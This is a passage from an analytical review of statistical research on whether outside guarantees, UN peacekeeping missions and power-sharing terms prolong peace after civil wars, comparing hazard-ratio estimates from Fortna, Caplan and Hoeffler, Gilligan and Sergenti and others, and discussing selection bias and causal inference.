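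Both figures describe the risk while the mission is in the country. Fortna made a second set of estimates that count a case as having peacekeepers even after they leave. In Cambodia, for example, the UN mission left in September 1993 and war resumed in July 1997. This is a failure without peacekeepers under the first method, but a failure with them under the second. Mozambique had years of peace after its UN mission left, but these count in favour of peacekeeping only under the second method.

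With the second method, the ratio drops to 0.43 for the whole period and 0.16 after the Cold War. Fortna regards these estimates as closer to what policymakers want to know, since a mission succeeds only if peace survives its departure. However, her tests suggest that the protection weakens over time, probably because missions leave. The 0.16 would then be an average of stronger early protection and weaker later protection.

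Like the estimates by Hartzell and colleagues, the post-Cold War estimates rest on few failures for the number of variables. War resumed in 20 of the 55 cases from these years, and the model has 11 variables, so there are fewer than two failures per variable. Fortna herself advises some caution. The standard error of the 0.32 estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.96, so the true reduction in risk could be anywhere from about 4 to 89 percent. The model for the whole period has about four failures per variable, but its result is weaker.

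Fortna's estimates probably understate how much longer ceasefires last with peacekeepers. Historians are more likely to record a ceasefire that collapsed within weeks if peacekeepers were there to witness it, so the data may leave out many short-lived ceasefires without peacekeepers.

Her results for different types of mission are even less certain. After the Cold War, the ratios were 0.14 for traditional missions of lightly armed troops, 0.19 for observers, 0.47 for multidimensional missions with large civilian staffs, and 0.57 for missions with authority to impose peace. These ratios come from groups of 7 to 12 cases, and peace failed in only one of the seven cases with observers. Considered separately, only the ratio for traditional missions differed detectably from 1, and only by a lenient standard. The results therefore give only a little support to the claim that observers protect peace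 better than armed enforcers.

Other researchers reached different conclusions from largely the same wars. According to Fortna, Doyle and Sambanis (2000), whose dataset she adapted, examined whether peace was holding two years after each war. They found strong evidence that multidimensional missions helped, weaker evidence for observer and enforcement missions, and none for traditional missions, which did best in Fortna's post-Cold War estimates. Amitabh Dubey (2002) applied survival analysis to their data and found that peacekeeping had no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

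The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A mission that delays renewed war from the first year to the fourth counts as a success in a two-year test but as a modest improvement in a survival model. But if the ranking of mission types reverses when researchers change the method or period, it is too unreliable to guide mission design.

### UN missions since 1990

Caplan and Hoeffler's *Why peace endures* (2017) covers more cases and a longer period after the Cold War. It examines 205 episodes of peace that began between 1990 and 2013, using the Uppsala threshold of 25 battle deaths a year. An estimated 66 percent lasted at least five years and 53 percent at least ten. The hazard of war resuming was 2.8 times as high after settlements, including ceasefires, as after victories.

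The hazard ratio for UN peacekeeping was 0.58, which suggests a lower risk of failure, but the confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from about 0.27 to 1.25, so the data are also compatible with a slightly higher risk. The model has only six variables and covers 178 episodes, 77 of which failed. With about 13 failures per variable, the estimate should be less sensitive to individual cases than the earlier ones. Still, only 34 of the 205 episodes had a peacekeeping mission.

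Caplan and Hoeffler also tested whether a mission protects peace after it leaves. When they included the years after departure, the ratio rose to 0.74, whereas in Fortna's data it fell. Neither of their ratios differs significantly from 1, so the rise may be due to chance. But it does not support Fortna's hope that missions leave behind a self-sustaining peace.

Results for UN missions that followed a settlement bear more directly on guarantees. The hazard of breakdown for a settlement with a UN mission was 0.21 times that for a settlement without one, with an interval of about 0.06 to 0.76. Compared with a victory, a settlement without a mission had 2.7 times the risk of breakdown and a settlement with a mission had about 0.56 times the risk, so a mission more than made up for the usual disadvantage of settlements. Caplan and Hoeffler warn that this finding rests on only 20 settlements with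 missions.

Caplan and Hoeffler also found a ratio of 0.31 for missions with a mandate to disarm, demobilize and reintegrate fighters. This fits the theory that settlements are most at risk during disarmament, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and they tested about eleven measures of UN involvement, so at least one such result could easily occur by chance. The evidence for missions after settlements is somewhat stronger, with a p-value of 0.017.

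Caplan and Hoeffler's estimates for personnel contradict those of Hultman and colleagues, who found that more troops reduced the risk of renewed war while other personnel had no such effect. In Caplan and Hoeffler's model, going from no troops to the average of 5,340 raised the risk by 48 percent, and going from no police to the average of 790 lowered it by 43 percent. The total number of UN personnel had no significant effect. These figures do not justify replacing soldiers with police. Large missions usually have many of both, so their effects are hard to separate, and protection that both provide may be attributed to only one. The UN may also send the most troops to the most dangerous places.

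Caplan and Hoeffler's definition of peace probably leads them to underestimate the benefit of guarantees. They count a conflict as over only when a year passes with fewer than 25 battle deaths, so their data exclude any peace that lasted less than a year. This would rule out Rwanda's eight months between the Arusha Accords and the genocide, as well as the eight treaties in Walter's study that collapsed within a year. If guarantors matter most in the first months, as the theory of disarmament predicts, leaving out early failures will make their contribution look smaller than it is.

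The low threshold may have a similar effect. A clash that kills 30 people ends the peace in Caplan and Hoeffler's data but would not count as a new civil war in Fortna's. A mission that prevented a return to full-scale war without stopping every clash would therefore look more effective in her study than in theirs.

More studies have not settled the disagreement. Caplan and Hoeffler list four in which peacekeeping reduced the risk of renewed war, one of them co-written by Hoeffler. On the other side, they cite work by Rudloff and Findley and a later analysis by Walter herself, in which UN peacekeeping had no significant effect. Walter's analysis used the same source to define peace as Caplan and Hoeffler did, so its null result is not fully independent of theirs.

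Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) take a much more positive view in their review of the field, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They call the statistical relationship between peacekeepers and peace extraordinary, despite well-known problems with the research, and want to move the debate from whether peacekeeping works to how, when and why. They also call for research on which mandates and combinations of personnel work best. Their review covers peacekeeping's role in reducing violence generally, not just the survival of settlements. A mission can protect civilians or contain fighting even if the treaty later fails, so their conclusion and Caplan and Hoeffler's weak overall result can both be right.

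### The estimates compared

The table below compares the main results. The last column converts each hazard ratio into a five-year survival rate, starting from the 63 percent of settlements that lasted five years in the count by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors or p-values.

| Study | Cases | What counts as a guarantee | Result | Five-year survival, from 63% |
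|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, recalculated | 15 wars with a signed treaty, 1940–90 | Outside promise of protection, excluding withdrawn or undelivered forces | 6 of 6 lasted, against 2 of 9 | no ratio |
| Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild | 38 settlements, 1945–98 | Third-party enforcer | 0.02 | 99% |
| Fortna | 109 periods of peace, 1947–99 | Peacekeepers present | 0.68 (0.27–1.71) | 73% (45–88%) |
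| Fortna | 51 periods of peace, 1989–99 | Peacekeepers present | 0.32 (0.11–0.96) | 86% (64–95%) |
| Fortna | 51 periods of peace, 1989–99 | Peacekeepers present at any time | 0.16 (0.04–0.62) | 93% (75–98%) |
| Caplan and Hoeffler | 178 periods of peace, 1990–2013 | UN mission present | 0.58 (0.27–1.25) | 76% (56–88%) |
| Caplan and Hoeffler | the same 178 | UN mission with a disarmament mandate | 0.31 (0.10–0.99) | 87% (63–96%) |
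| Caplan and Hoeffler | the same 178 | UN mission after a settlement | 0.21 (0.06–0.76) | 91% (71–97%) |

Only the first two rows and the last compare settlements with and without a guarantee, and all three strongly favour guarantees. The other rows mix settlements with victories and truces, and most show a smaller or less certain difference. Of the three direct comparisons, the ratio of 0.21 is the most useful guide to the size of the difference, because it comes from the largest sample and counts UN missions whether or not they succeeded. Its range runs from 71 percent, a modest improvement on 63 percent, to 97 percent, which is nearly complete safety.

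The conversion raises 63 percent to the power of the hazard ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 would give 79 percent survival and the ratio of 0.02 gives 99 percent. Lowering the ratio from 0.5 to 0.02 makes the hazard 25 times smaller but adds only 20 percentage points to survival, because only 21 percent of settlements would fail at 0.5. For someone planning a mission, the difference between 0.02 and 0.1 therefore matters much less than the difference between 0.5 and 1.

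These percentages only illustrate scale, because the 63 percent figure covers settlements both with and without a guarantee. If guarantees help, the rate for settlements without one must be lower than 63 percent.

How much lower depends on how many settlements had a guarantee. Suppose half did, and let s be the survival rate of the rest. The two groups must average 63 percent, so

½s + ½s^HR = 0.63.

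With a hazard ratio of 0.5, 53 percent of settlements without a guarantee survive, compared with 73 percent of those with one. With a ratio of 0.21, the two rates are 42 and 84 percent. With 0.02, they are 29 and 98 percent, close to the 22 and 100 percent among Walter's wars with a signed treaty. Using the pooled 63 percent as the rate for settlements without a guarantee therefore overstates the survival rate of guaranteed settlements and understates the gap between the two groups. At a ratio of 0.21, the gap is 42 percentage points instead of 28.

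## Whether guarantees cause the longer peace

If the hazard ratio of 0.21 reflects the effect of UN missions, they prevent most of the failures that would otherwise follow a settlement. But the same ratio could arise if missions did nothing and the UN chose settlements that were going to last anyway. A randomised trial would distinguish between these explanations. If the UN received more requests for missions than it could afford and chose among them by lot, the settlements with and without missions would on average be alike in every other respect, including unmeasured ones, so missions would be the likely cause of any large difference in survival.

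Nobody has assigned guarantees to peace settlements by lottery. The next best test is a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines which settlements get guarantees for reasons unrelated to the prospects of peace. An example would be a budget crisis that cancelled missions in alphabetical order. A Security Council decision doesn't meet this condition if the Council sends troops where it expects a treaty to hold. To isolate the effect of enforcement, the event would also have to leave aid, mediation and monitoring unchanged.

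It would have to affect enough settlements, too. In a trial that gave guarantees to half of them, researchers who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a given hazard ratio (HR) at the usual 5 percent standard would need to observe roughly this many failures:

d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)².

For a ratio of 0.5, d is about 65 failures. If 37 percent of settlements fail, reaching that number requires about 175 settlements, but Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild found 38 in more than half a century. For a ratio of 0.21, 13 failures are enough, or about 35 settlements. So even if guarantees had been assigned at random, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect from the historical record.

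In a 1984 study of international crises, Wilkenfeld and Brecher noticed that the UN tended to get involved in the most serious ones, but they did not adjust for this when they concluded that the UN did little to prevent new crises (Fortna and Howard 2008, *Pitfalls and Prospects in the Peacekeeping Literature*). Another 15 to 20 years passed before anyone compared cases with and without peacekeepers and allowed for how the UN chose where to send them.

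### Which settlements get a guarantee

Suppose there are 100 settlements, 50 easy and 50 hard. Without a guarantee, 80 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones would last five years. A guarantee halves the hazard in both groups, which raises survival to 89 and 63 percent. Guarantors can mount only 50 missions. The table shows what a researcher would find if guarantors favoured easy or hard cases.

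| | Guarantors take 40 easy and 10 hard cases | Guarantors take 10 easy and 40 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a guarantee | 84% | 68% |
| Survival of the same 50 if they had none | 72% | 48% |
| Survival of the other 50 settlements | 48% | 72% |
| Apparent hazard ratio | 0.23 | 1.15 |

The true ratio is 0.5 in both columns. When guarantors favour easy cases, the apparent benefit is 36 percentage points, three times the real benefit. When they favour hard cases, guarantees appear slightly harmful, although they actually raise survival by 20 points.

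Fortna tested which wars drew peacekeepers and concluded that missions with the parties' consent tend to go where peace is harder to keep. Peace is usually most stable after one side wins, and peacekeepers followed only 11 percent of the wars that ended that way. They followed more than 60 percent of those that ended with a treaty and more than 78 percent of those that ended in an informal truce. Countries with large armies seldom received them. India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines resisted missions in their own civil wars, though they took part in missions elsewhere.

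This pattern strongly affects her estimates. After the Cold War, fighting resumed in 36 percent of the cases with UN peacekeepers and 37 percent of those without. The hazard ratio for UN peacekeeping was 0.51 after she adjusted for the features of each war. Most of the estimated benefit therefore appears only after the adjustment, and its reliability depends on which features she could measure.

Gilligan and Stedman, whose work Fortna summarises, found that a war's death toll was one of the best predictors of UN intervention. This also suggests that the UN tends to go to harder cases, because deadlier wars are more likely to resume. But they counted deaths over the whole war, including those after the UN arrived. The genocide in Rwanda took place after the UN had intervened, so its deaths cannot explain why the UN went there. Fortna found no clear link between a war's death toll and whether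 a mission was sent with the parties' consent.

Some of her results suggest instead that peacekeepers went to easier cases. After the Cold War, the UN was less likely to send peacekeepers to countries that depended on exports of raw materials, which can fund a new war. Missions with consent were, if anything, more common after long wars, which tend to be followed by longer peace. Her clearest evidence that peacekeepers went to hard cases is that missions were less common after one side had won. That doesn't apply to a comparison between settlements, since none of those wars ended in victory.

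Dwyer used data from 1989 to 2014 to study why outsiders promise guarantees in some conflicts and not in others. She found that outsiders are more likely to give a guarantee if they believe that the parties prefer a settlement to more fighting. Guarantees therefore tend to go to easy cases, but researchers find the parties' preference for settlement very hard to measure. Diplomats who have spent months with both delegations may know who is sincere, but this information is usually missing from datasets coded from news reports and treaty texts.

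Her finding about capacity is more encouraging. If a poor regional organisation sends observers where a rich one would have sent an army, the difference between the two missions depends more on money than on danger. Researchers could use that difference to test whether guarantees prolong peace, but they would need to account for the fact that poor organisations tend to be in poor regions, where peace is also more fragile.

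### Treaties that exist because of a guarantee

RENAMO signed a treaty in Mozambique only after FRELIMO had accepted outside enforcement. Without an offer of enforcement, there might have been no treaty, and Mozambique would not appear in a study of settlements. Comparisons of signed settlements can therefore mislead even if such offers are made at random.

Suppose a lottery determines which 50 of 100 negotiations are offered guarantees. Each half includes 20 negotiations in which the parties trust each other enough to sign without a guarantee and 30 in which they will sign only with one. The trusting parties' treaties last in 80 percent of cases without a guarantee and 90 percent with one, while the fearful parties' treaties last in 60 percent. With the offer, all 50 negotiations produce a treaty, and 36 of those treaties (72 percent) last. Without it, only 20 produce a treaty, and 16 of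 those (80 percent) last. Comparing only the signed treaties would suggest that guarantees shorten peace, even though they more than doubled the number of lasting settlements.

King and Zeng's *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) discusses the general problem of post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers hold constant something that the supposed cause has changed. Fortna's models hold constant whether the parties signed a treaty, which is a mistake if the prospect of peacekeepers persuaded them to sign. But leaving the treaty out is also a mistake, because a treaty may attract peacekeepers and also make peace last for other reasons.

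When it is impossible to separate two changes, King and Zeng suggest studying them together. Here that would mean comparing negotiations that led to a guaranteed treaty with negotiations that had neither a treaty nor a guarantee. Walter's 17 wars with negotiations allow something close to this comparison. All 6 with a guarantee succeeded, compared with 2 of the 11 without one. The result would be more useful to a mediator at the start of talks than to one who already has both signatures and wants to know what a force would add.

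### The missing comparison cases

One of King and Zeng's two examples was Doyle and Sambanis's finding that peacebuilding is more likely to succeed with a multidimensional UN mission. The data covered 124 civil wars since the Second World War, only seven of which had such a mission. In the model that King and Zeng reproduced, the odds of success are 23 times as high with a mission, and the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 195.

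Treating this as a causal effect means predicting how those seven wars would have turned out without the UN, and how the others would have turned out with it. Predictions are more reliable between observed cases than beyond them. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who knows how much aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. An estimate for two disasters will probably be fairly close, but an estimate for four depends heavily on which curve the researcher chooses.

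With many variables, the boundary between the two kinds of prediction is the convex hull of the data. For two variables on a graph, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. King and Zeng took each war, changed whether it had a UN mission, and checked whether this hypothetical war lay inside the hull. All the hypothetical wars lay outside, most of them far outside. By their measure of distance, an average of only 1.3 percent of the real wars were close to each hypothetical one.

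Treaties explain part of this. The parties had signed a treaty in all seven wars with a multidimensional mission but in only about 20 percent of the others. That leaves about 23 wars with a treaty but no such mission to compare with the seven, before accounting for differences in wealth, death toll or length.

King and Zeng then showed how much the conclusion depends on the model. They added a single term that let the mission's effect vary with the length of the war. The new model fitted the observed wars about as well as the old one, but in it the mission multiplies the odds of success by

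exp(0.262 + 0.037 × length of the war in months).

In the new model, the odds double for a war that lasted one year and rise about 110-fold for one that lasted ten. The original model gives a 23-fold rise for both, and the two models agree only for a war of about six and a half years. A planner who switched from the original model to the new one would move the shortest wars from first to last in line for missions.

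King and Zeng do not claim that the new model is better, and there is little basis for choosing between the two. The added term has a p-value of 0.001, but a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the models fit, suggests that chance would produce an improvement this large about 22 percent of the time. These two standard tests of the same term probably give such different results because there were only seven missions.

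Sambanis and Doyle defended their work in *No Easy Choices* (2007). Sambanis also supported it in a World Bank working paper, *Short-term and long-term effects of United Nations peace operations*, in which he revised the dataset, applied several estimation methods and again found robust positive effects. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one equation. It is a weaker answer to King and Zeng, because several methods can agree while all extrapolating from the same unsuitable cases.

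However, King and Zeng's test is hard to pass, and they describe it as conservative, especially when there are many variables. With ten control variables and 122 wars, even fairly ordinary wars can lie at the edge of the data on some combination of features. Using fewer variables would make the test easier to pass, but the model would then adjust for fewer differences between wars. The dispute continued in a second article by King and Zeng (2007) and a further reply (2009). Their objection does not show that UN missions fail, and they say explicitly that they are judging the evidence for the claim, not whether it is true.

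### Matching similar wars

Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, accepted that earlier studies had compared very different wars and tried to correct this with matching, which pairs cases that had a UN mission with cases that had none but were similar in other measured respects. They dropped cases without a good match, so their estimate depends less on the assumed form of the statistical model but applies only to the kinds of wars that remain.

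Gilligan and Sergenti examined conflicts after the Cold War. One catalogue of evaluations lists 20 countries for their study, including Angola, Lebanon, Tajikistan and Indonesia. All 20 hosted a UN mission in that period, so the findings probably rest on a few dozen missions at most, some during wars and some after them.

Where a war had already ended, UN missions lengthened the peace. Dorn and Collins (2020), in *Peacekeeping Works*, quote an estimate that if the risk of a return to war was 1 percent a month without the UN, it was 0.144 percent with it. At those rates, peace would last five years in 55 percent of cases without the UN and 92 percent with it. The implied hazard ratio of about 0.14 is close to Fortna's 0.16 and to the 0.21 that Caplan and Hoeffler found after settlements.

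Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between wars. But for those differences alone to produce a ratio of 0.14, the UN would have had to choose wars with only a seventh of the risk of others that looked alike on the measured factors. That would take remarkable foresight, and the UN also sent missions to Angola and Rwanda, where the settlements collapsed. It is more plausible that the UN had partial foresight. If the wars it chose were already half as risky as the matched cases, the true ratio would be about 0.29, which is still a large effect.

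Gilligan and Sergenti found that missions had no causal effect when they arrived during a war. But Kathman and Benson, using monthly data on troop numbers, found that forces of about 10,000 significantly improved the chances of ending hostilities, while smaller forces did much less (reported in University at Buffalo, *Robust UN troop levels required to quickly bring civil wars to peaceful resolutions*, 2019).

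Both findings could be right, since a comparison between having a mission and having none treats a small force like a large one. The UN may also send 10,000 troops only when a deal is near, in which case a large force would be a sign that the war was ending rather than a cause of its end. If Kathman and Benson are right that large forces help end wars, studies that begin after the war miss part of what peacekeepers achieve.

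### Looking for chance in the assignment of missions

Matching adjusts for the reasons missions go where they do. An instrumental variable can make that adjustment unnecessary, if researchers find one that affects where missions go and affects peace only through the missions. Gilligan and Sergenti considered this approach invalid and impracticable for UN peacekeeping. Others have tried it since, including Vivalt in the 2015 working paper *Peacekeepers Help, Governments Hinder*.

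Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020), in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, used the rotation of African states through the temporary seats on the UN Security Council to estimate the effect of peacekeepers on violence. A state with a seat has more influence over where peacekeepers go, and the rotation does not depend on how a particular war is developing. They found that states with more power on the Council got more peacekeepers sent to the places they preferred, and that these peacekeepers helped to protect civilians. This is some of the best evidence that peacekeepers cause violence to fall. But the study measured violence against civilians in African civil wars, not whether peace settlements survived. These outcomes can differ, because peacekeepers can save many lives in a war that no treaty has ended, and a treaty can survive while militias continue to attack villages.

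The method is also sensitive to small violations of its main assumption. Suppose that having a friend on the Council raises a country's chance of getting a mission from 30 to 50 percent and its chance of lasting peace from 55 to 60 percent. The estimated effect of a mission is then 5 ÷ 20, or 25 percentage points. If the friend also uses its seat to obtain aid or a better mediator, and that alone adds 2 points to the chance of peace, the true effect of the mission is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 points, and the estimate is 10 points too high.

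In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) estimated how missions were related to the outbreak, escalation, continuation and recurrence of conflict, then simulated what would have happened between 2001 and 2013 under other UN policies. They calculated that with $200 billion of spending and strong mandates, the UN could have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with no peacekeeping, and saved about 150,000 lives. Simulating these pathways together is useful because a mission that shortens one war may also prevent the next. However, the simulation assumes that the estimated relationships are causal, so it cannot provide separate evidence that they are.

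Recent work has turned to comparisons within countries. Zeng (2025), in *In Search of Lost Peace*, matched the locations of UN deployments in Africa with those of violent events and followed places before and after peacekeepers arrived. Conflict became less likely and stayed less likely, but deaths rose in the long run after the UN withdrew in stages. Satellite images of lights at night showed little sign of a local economic recovery.

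This design removes many differences between countries, because two districts of the same state usually share a government and a treaty. It still assumes that districts with and without peacekeepers would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is doubtful if the UN sends troops where it expects trouble. Fighters may also move to a district without a base. And because the treaty covers both districts, comparing them provides little evidence about whether the guarantee preserved the settlement as a whole. However, the rise in deaths after withdrawal adds to doubts about whether missions leave a peace that can last without them.

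These studies do not yield a single estimate because they measure success differently. *Effectiveness of Peacekeeping Operations* (Di Salvatore and Ruggeri 2017) lists compliance with ceasefires, periods of peace with stable politics, and the protection of civilians among the measures in use. Studies with stronger designs have mostly examined local violence or harm to civilians. The main evidence on the survival of settlements still comes from regression and matching.

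### Separating enforcement from the rest of the mission

Even if UN missions were assigned at random, comparing settlements with and without them would measure the effect of everything a mission brings, not just the guarantee. Soldiers arrive with election officials, police trainers, mediators and monitors. Donors often follow, partly because the UN's presence reassures them. The Security Council's approval can also make a settlement look legitimate, so a leader who breaks it loses support abroad.

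Doyle and Sambanis's strongest finding concerned multidimensional missions, which combine the most activities. King and Zeng note that Doyle and Sambanis's other models, which used different measures of UN intervention, showed no effect for any specific type. Sambanis (2008) argues in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of United Nations Peace Operations* that the UN should not use multidimensional missions to enforce a peace, because it cannot fight wars. In his view, they contribute more to the quality of peace. If so, much of their benefit may come from work that a purely military guarantor would not do.

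Fortna's results for enforcement missions are the closest to a direct test, but they are too imprecise to help much. From 1947 to 1999, the hazard ratio was 1.88, so war was more likely to resume where these missions were present. The 95 percent confidence interval implied by the standard error runs from about 0.5 to 7. After the Cold War, enforcement missions went only to wars with at least three factions and tended to go to the deadlier ones. A high ratio could therefore reflect the kinds of wars they were sent to rather than the missions' effects.

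Dwyer's classification could allow better tests. She separates guarantees that monitor compliance from those that give practical support and those that authorise force to protect the parties. She excludes missions that only do less dangerous work, such as supervising elections. She wanted to explain why outsiders give each type of guarantee, but other researchers could compare how long peace lasts under each.

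The small number of cases would still be a serious obstacle. Even four elements, such as force, money, monitoring and mediation, give 16 combinations if each can be present or absent. Caplan and Hoeffler had 20 settlements with UN missions, barely more than one for each combination, and most missions have several of the elements. Matanock and Lichtenheld's finding on conditional incentives shows that researchers can measure one element while controlling for another, but it does not show that either was assigned at random.

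The elements of a guarantee also affect one another. A threat can be strong enough to deter an attack when inspectors prevent mistaken punishments, but too weak without inspectors, so there may be no single figure for the effect of enforcement alone.

For UN missions as a whole, a hazard ratio between 0.2 and 0.8 is defensible, though this range is a judgement and not a confidence interval. Matching and the comparison of settlements both give figures near the bottom of the range, but the true ratio would be higher if missions went modestly more often to easy cases, or if their effect weakens after they leave. Ratios close to 1 are harder to reconcile with the matching result, although Caplan and Hoeffler's estimate for all types of peace does not exclude them. If half of all settlements would last five years without a mission, a ratio in this range means that between 57 and 87 percent would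 last with one.

Enforcement may account for much of that difference or none of it. Suppose a mission's overall ratio is 0.4, and the effects of its parts multiply. If the combined ratio for money, mediation and monitoring is 0.8, the ratio for enforcement is 0.5, so it halves the remaining risk. If their combined ratio is 0.4, enforcement adds nothing. The statistical record fits both possibilities, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as settlements that held without an armed guarantor.

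## Power-sharing as an internal guarantee

The parties to a settlement can also build protection into its terms. Power-sharing gives each side part of the country's government, army, territory or wealth. Like a third-party guarantee, this can make an attack harder or less tempting, even if no outsider intervenes. But power-sharing also depends on the parties keeping their promises, and a side that grows stronger may take back what it has shared.

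### What each kind protects

In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) distinguish four kinds of power-sharing: political, military, territorial and economic. Within each kind, former enemies may share power by making decisions together or divide it by running separate parts.

Political power-sharing gives each side cabinet posts, parliamentary seats or a veto. Lebanon's 1989 Taif Agreement, for example, enlarged the parliament to 108 seats and split them equally between Christians and Muslims. Such terms protect a side that expects to lose elections, and ministers can warn their party of hostile plans. But ministers cannot stop a military attack, and the president can often dismiss them.

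Military power-sharing, which covers the ranks, the officer corps and the defence ministry, offers the most direct protection against an attack. Mozambique's settlement and Rwanda's Arusha Accords, for example, both provided for a joint army. The degree of protection depends on who commands the mixed units, because former rebels scattered among government battalions have to follow their former enemies' orders.

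Under territorial power-sharing, a region gets its own government and often its own police. A movement that loses the national election can still hold office there, and its supporters have somewhere to retreat to. This does little for a group whose members live all over the country, and governments often fear that autonomy will lead to secession.

Economic power-sharing reserves land, state jobs or a share of revenue for each side. Sudan's 2005 peace agreement gave the southern government about half of the revenue from southern oil. Such terms protect the livelihoods of a movement's supporters and leave the government with less money for a new war. They are weak if the government collects the revenue and can delay paying the other side its share.

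### Replacing part of the outside threat

In the worked example, an equal split with disarmed rebels holds only if the expected punishment, gL, is at least 30. Suppose instead that the rebels keep enough units to cut the value of an attack from 80 to 60. The condition becomes

50 ≥ 60 − gL, which means gL ≥ 10.

When power-sharing lowers the value of an attack, the punishment needed to deter it falls by the same amount. If a guarantor can inflict a loss of 100, the government must believe the guarantor is 30 percent likely to act in the first case but only 10 percent likely in the second. Even a guarantor with a 10 percent chance of acting is therefore barely enough to protect an equal split if the rebels keep their units, though it cannot protect any treaty that disarms them.

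Those units also create a danger, because if the government has cut its own army, the rebels might expect 55 from a surprise attack. The guarantor would then have to threaten the rebels with a punishment of at least 5, as well as the government with 10. Power-sharing therefore works best when it makes defence easier without making attack easier. For example, garrisons in the rebels' home region are safer for both sides than rebel tanks near the capital.

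This would explain why the settlements in Walter's study with weak outside guarantees had extensive internal arrangements. Sudan is the clearest case. The Addis Ababa Agreement of 1972, which ended 17 years of war between the government and southern rebels, had no outside protection except Haile Selassie's promise. But it gave the south a regional assembly and executive, and provided for an army of 12,000 in the region, half of them southerners. Any change needed the support of three-quarters of the national parliament and two-thirds of southern voters.

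The peace ended after President Jaafar Nimeiri began to dismantle the internal protections. He tried to move southern battalions to the north, and soldiers at Bor mutinied in May 1983. In June he split the south into three weaker regions by decree, without the required vote. The war that followed lasted until 2005.

This sequence fits the example, since the danger grew as the south lost its own troops and government. However, Nimeiri's interests had also changed. He needed southern support against his northern rivals in the early 1970s, but by 1983 he had made peace with some of them, and prospectors had found oil in the south. The agreement may have lasted because he valued the alliance rather than because 6,000 southern soldiers deterred him. Walter's pattern could also arise if guarantors sent fewer troops where the parties already trusted each other enough to share power.

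### Whether more kinds bring longer peace

Hartzell and Hoddie studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and found that peace was more likely to last when a settlement contained more kinds of power-sharing. They attribute this to a greater sense of security among former enemies, and developed the argument in their book *Crafting Peace* (2007). Their 2001 study with Rothchild, which gave a hazard ratio of 0.04 for territorial autonomy, also covered 38 settlements from the same years, so the results of both studies almost certainly depend on the same few failed settlements.

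In *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)*, Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020) tried to replicate the finding with newer data. Their database contains 286 agreements from 60 countries, signed between 1989 and 2016. They used the same type of survival model and nearly the same control variables as *Crafting Peace*, and followed each agreement for five years. Their index runs from 0 to 6 and counts political, economic, military, judicial and civil service power-sharing, as well as places on commissions and similar bodies.

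Each additional kind of power-sharing multiplied the hazard by 0.83, but this effect was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.59 to 1.19. An agreement with three more kinds than another would have an estimated hazard ratio of about 0.58. If the five-year survival rate started at 63 percent, that would raise it to 77 percent, with a confidence interval from 46 to 91 percent. The replication therefore does not confirm the original claim, but a large benefit remains possible.

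Fontana and colleagues also departed from the original by leaving territorial terms out of their index, because such terms disperse power and do not require the parties to decide together. If autonomy produced much of the original result, an index without it would look weaker. PAIC also records the parties' promises, not whether they carried them out.

When Fontana and colleagues distinguished between kinds of power-sharing, only places on commissions were clearly associated with longer peace. The hazard ratio for representing the main groups on commissions was 0.28, with an interval from about 0.09 to 0.85. They suggest that parties often set up commissions early, which makes these promises more likely to be kept, and that leaders can leave unpopular decisions to the commissions. But they tested nine terms in the model. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still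 be a 37 percent chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Even if the effect is real, it is modest in absolute terms. Fontana and colleagues report that agreements with this provision were 8 percent more likely to survive than agreements with no power-sharing. Given the hazard ratio, this implies that about 90 percent of agreements with no power-sharing survived in their model, which left little room for improvement.

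The evidence on military power-sharing is more contradictory. In the same model, military representation was associated with 2.7 times the risk of renewed conflict, though the estimate is imprecise and significant only by a lenient standard. DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen (2009), however, found in *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* that agreements lasted longer if they provided for military integration or territorial autonomy, while provisions for shared government did not have this effect.

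Part of the explanation may be that many parties never carry out the military terms. In a second article from 2003, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell examined 16 agreements with such terms and found that peace was more likely to last where the parties implemented them fully. They regard implementation as a credible sign that a leader wants peace, because giving enemy officers posts in his own army is risky and angers some of his followers. But causation could also run the other way, since renewed fighting stops armies from merging, and 16 cases are too few to separate these explanations.

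In *Fostering Peace after Civil War* (2009), Mattes and Savun group treaty terms by how they work. Some reduce a side's fear of what its opponent could do to it, as a share of government may. Others increase what a side would lose by going back to war. In the worked example, the first group makes the rebels safer after they disarm, while the second lowers what either side can expect from fighting. Mattes and Savun found that both kinds help peace last. According to Johnson, whose study distinguishes more types of power-sharing, they also found some evidence in favour of political power-sharing, which most other researchers consider especially unstable.

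None of these studies directly tests whether power-sharing can replace an outside guarantee. A direct test would compare how much power-sharing helps in settlements with and without peacekeepers. If the two are substitutes, power-sharing should make less difference where peacekeepers are present.

### Deals that expire at the election

Rebels may accept a share of power and still go back to war before they disarm. Johnson argues in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* that this happens because the government usually has both a military and an electoral advantage. It keeps some forces throughout the transition, and it controls the state's money and offices during the campaign. If a coalition lasts only until the vote, rebels who expect to lose have good reason to leave while they can still fight.

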